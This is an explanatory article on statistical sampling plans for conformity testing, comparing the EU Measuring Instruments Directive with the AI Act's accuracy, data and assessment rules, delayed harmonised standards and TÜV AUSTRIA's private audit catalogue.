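Under the Measuring Instruments Directive (2014/32/EU), a notified body (an organisation that an EU country has approved to check products) can test either every instrument or a sample from each lot. The advisory *Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018) from WELMEC, a cooperation between Europe's authorities for legal measurement, explains the directive's two conditions for sampling. The defect rate at which a lot has a 95% chance of acceptance must be below 1%, and the defect rate at which it has a 5% chance must be below 7%.

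In other words, a lot that is 1% defective may pass at most 95% of the time, and a lot that is 7% defective at most 5% of the time. If the plan allows no defects, the second condition requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.93) = 41.3, or 42 instruments.

A lot that is 1% defective passes this plan 65.6% of the time, so the first condition holds too. WELMEC also gives (42, 0) as the smallest single plan that complies. A manufacturer who wants to lose fewer good lots can agree on a larger plan with the notified body. The second and fourth plans in this table are from the guide, and the third follows from the binomial formula:

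| Plan | Lot 0.5% defective passes | Lot 1% defective passes | Lot 7% defective passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (42, 0) | 81.0% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| (50, 0) | 77.8% | 60.5% | 2.7% |
| (88, 2) | 99.0% | 94.1% | 4.9% |
| (125, 2) | 97.5% | 86.9% | 0.6% |

The first condition sets a maximum probability of acceptance, whereas a limit on the producer's risk would set a minimum. The plan (109, 3) would meet the second condition but fail the first, because it would accept lots with 1% defective instruments 97.6% of the time. Both conditions therefore protect the buyer, and the directive leaves manufacturers to manage their own risk. WELMEC warns that (50, 0) has a producer's risk of about 40% and recommends it only for manufacturers whose production control leaves very few defects.

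The guide also allows double plans. For a lot of 501 to 1,200 instruments, the notified body can test 50, accept the lot if there are no defects and reject it if there are two or more. If there is exactly one defect, it tests another 50 and accepts the lot only if all of those are good. A lot that is 0.1% defective needs about 52 tests on average under this plan, compared with 80 under the corresponding single plan.

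An AI law couldn't copy these rules unchanged. The meter test samples copies of a design, but copies of a trained model are identical, so the sample would have to consist of test cases. The limits are also too loose for a claim of "at most 1%", since a lot that is 3% defective passes the plan (88, 2) half the time. But the directive is a clear precedent for writing the risks of a sampling plan into law.

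### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its strictest testing rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and recruitment. Others are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. The X-ray system would probably belong to the second group, because Annex I includes the law on medical devices.

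*Article 9*, in the text published by the European Commission, is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a sampling plan. Before putting a system on the market, a provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Setting the threshold first prevents the provider from choosing one that fits the result. But the article doesn't set the threshold or how strong the evidence must be that a system meets it.

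*Article 10* requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. These requirements partly define the population to be tested. Providers must assess the quantity of data they need, but the article sets no minimum and doesn't mention random sampling.

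Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life, and the instructions for use must state that level. The article doesn't require a confidence bound. A provider could therefore test the X-ray system on 300 images, count three failures and declare an accuracy of 99%, although the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.6%.

An authority that doubts the declared accuracy could test the system itself. WELMEC summarises a suitable standard for checking declared quality levels, ISO 2859-4, whose sampling plans keep the risk of contradicting a correct declaration below 5%. With 300 random images and a declared failure rate of 1%, an authority keeping to this risk could contradict the provider only if at least seven images failed. A provider who had to prove the same 1% with 95% confidence would need all 300 images to pass. With one to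 six failures, the test neither proves nor refutes the claim, so the outcome depends on whether the provider has to prove it or the authority has to disprove it.

Under *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. Providers of biometric systems can choose this route only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. For products covered by Annex I, the assessment follows the law that governs the product.

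A notified body working under Annex VII examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also ask for more tests or run its own, but the Act doesn't specify how many test cases to use.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The old test result doesn't automatically cover the changed system, though the exemption may be practical.

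### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law whose text is on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. A system already on the market by the date for its annex doesn't have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

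The law gives late standards as one reason for the delay. The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

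By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published, EN 18286 on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider still needs another standard, or its own judgement, to decide how many X-rays to test its system on.

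The standards on accuracy are still drafts. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period for prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Germany's institute, DIN, still lists it as a draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, with a version dated January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a separate draft, prEN 18229-4, with requirements and guidance on accuracy alone. That draft applies across sectors, so it can hardly set one failure rate for X-rays, job applications and border checks. It could still include a method for calculating how many random cases a chosen failure rate requires. ISO/DTR 24962 covers sampling more directly, but as a technical report it would offer guidance rather than requirements.

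### Should the law contain numbers?

Nessler and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act in 2023 for demanding a huge amount of documentation without defining any "testable quality requirements". They noted that it never mentioned selecting test cases at random. They also objected to the view, which they saw in both the draft and the standards committees, that real guarantees of how well a system works would be unrealistic and too complex. They argued that an assessment without such guarantees creates an illusion of trust. As a comparison, they cited medicine, where researchers measure a drug's effect in randomised studies.

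The criticism still largely applies to the final text. Article 9 requires something like their minimum performance requirements, although the provider chooses the level, and Article 10 points towards a defined domain. Their third element, a statistical test on independent random cases, is missing from the articles on risk management, data and accuracy.

TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and proposed solutions for the assessment of AI systems*, a position paper from November 2023, rejects "purely paper- and document-based reviews" of risky applications and argues that statistical testing should be the binding core of every assessment. It calls the standards committees' attempts to define a representative data set nonsensical, and warns that under the definition at the time, different organisations could assess systems differently.

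Two notified bodies could easily report that they had tested against the same 1% failure-rate threshold when one test was much stricter than the other. Suppose that one body requires 299 random X-rays without a failure, while the other accepts at most one failure in 100 random X-rays. A system with a true failure rate of 2% would pass the first test about once in 400 attempts and the second 40% of the time.

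The paper also rejects the objection that thorough testing is too expensive, reporting that even audits of complex models have been economically justifiable. It gives no costs, and this isn't independent evidence, because TÜV AUSTRIA sells such audits and recommends its own method to the Commission. But a rough calculation supports the claim for moderate failure rates. If a radiologist needs a minute per image, judging 299 X-rays takes about five hours, and judging 3,137 takes about 52. The claim that guarantees are unrealistic is much stronger for a failure-rate limit of one in a million, because judging enough images would take almost 50,000 hours.

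There are good reasons not to put one failure rate in the Act. A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, while a wrongly sorted email usually wastes a few minutes, so a limit of 1% could be too lax for one use and needlessly strict for another. Standards are also usually easier to amend than laws. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that harmonised standards are harder to write because the technical questions are still being researched.

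These are reasons for letting the limit rate vary by use, but they don't explain why the consumer's risk should also be left open. The Measuring Instruments Directive sets out requirements for different kinds of instrument in separate annexes, but uses the same two conditions for sampling. An AI law could similarly let a provider or sector set the limit rate and require everyone to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. It would also have to require random cases from the stated domain, because a confidence level means little without them.

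Leaving the details to standards also gives the standards bodies considerable influence over what the law means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that these bodies develop the AI standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a standard sets a sample size or a confidence level, people affected by the system will want to know who chose it and why.

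### A private scheme that does require sampling

TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue already contains most of what its authors find missing from the Act. Besides software security, ethics and data privacy, it has 13 sections of functional requirements, covering a system from the description of its purpose to its operation and documentation. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the provider must meet all three requirements set by Nessler and colleagues, including the statistical test on independent cases. For example, if a provider claims that a model detects defects with 99.5% accuracy, the auditors expect statistical evidence. A zero-failure plan for that claim needs 598 cases at 95% confidence.

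Under the catalogue, as under the Act, the acceptable failure rate depends on the risks and legal obligations of the particular use, so no single rate applies to every system. Every provider still has to turn that limit into something measurable and test the system against it.

A general duty to test may not be enough, because a provider could report a test result that doesn't support its claim. The auditors list typical mistakes that could lead to this: using test sets too small for confident conclusions, neglecting statistical testing, doing it under wrong assumptions, and using test data that doesn't represent the real application.

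Some had chosen the wrong measure, such as accuracy alone. If 1% of a hospital's images show pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is right 99% of the time, so it would meet a 1% limit on all failures while missing every sick patient. The auditors want providers to report precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of the system's pneumonia labels that are correct, and recall is the share of pneumonia cases that it finds.

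Leakage was another problem. Some developers had put images from the same video sequence in both the training and test sets. Others had prepared all their data together before dividing it, for instance by rescaling measurements or capping extreme values. The test cases then influenced the averages and limits used to prepare the training data. This is easy to overlook because the developer may never have trained the model on a test case directly.

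The auditors also describe providers who looked mainly at cases that met their expectations. Some had found systematic weaknesses in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score seemed good enough. Random sampling doesn't prevent this mistake, which is one reason the catalogue also requires inspecting the model's decisions case by case.

Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how many systems they audited or how often they found each mistake, so their list is good evidence that these problems occur in practice, but not of how common they are. Companies that pay for a voluntary audit may also differ from those that don't.

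The scheme is private, and Schweighofer and colleagues state that it is neither an accredited conformity assessment scheme nor the notified assessment that the AI Act requires. A certificate confirms that a system met the catalogue's requirements, but a provider can't use it in place of the legal procedure. The researchers expect their approach to meet the coming standards, but nobody can check this until the standards are final. The accredited schemes that existed in September 2025, when they wrote, focused more on management practices or individual aspects of performance.

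### Other official requirements

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published a technical report, TR 103 910, on testing systems based on machine learning. Fraunhofer FOKUS wrote it with the University of Göttingen and Germany's Federal Network Agency. The institute's announcement, *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, describes the report's metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, and highlights risk-based testing as especially suitable. The announcement does not mention random sampling, a confidence level or a defined population of cases.

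Risk-based testing concentrates on the parts of a system where failures are most likely or would do the most harm. This is a sensible way to find dangerous faults with a limited budget, but like combinatorial testing, it doesn't by itself measure the failure rate in use.

The Digital Omnibus largely removes machines from the direct scope of the AI Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements, including those on testing, data and accuracy, and must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot that uses a trained model to detect people will then have to meet them.

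For civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the EU's aviation law. In both fields, the rules therefore start from requirements that refer to an intended purpose but don't call for random sampling or a stated confidence level. The Commission could still add both. Engineers in these fields are already used to numerical limits, since IEC 61508 sets maximum failure rates for safety functions and civil aviation has worked with a target of one failure in a billion hours.
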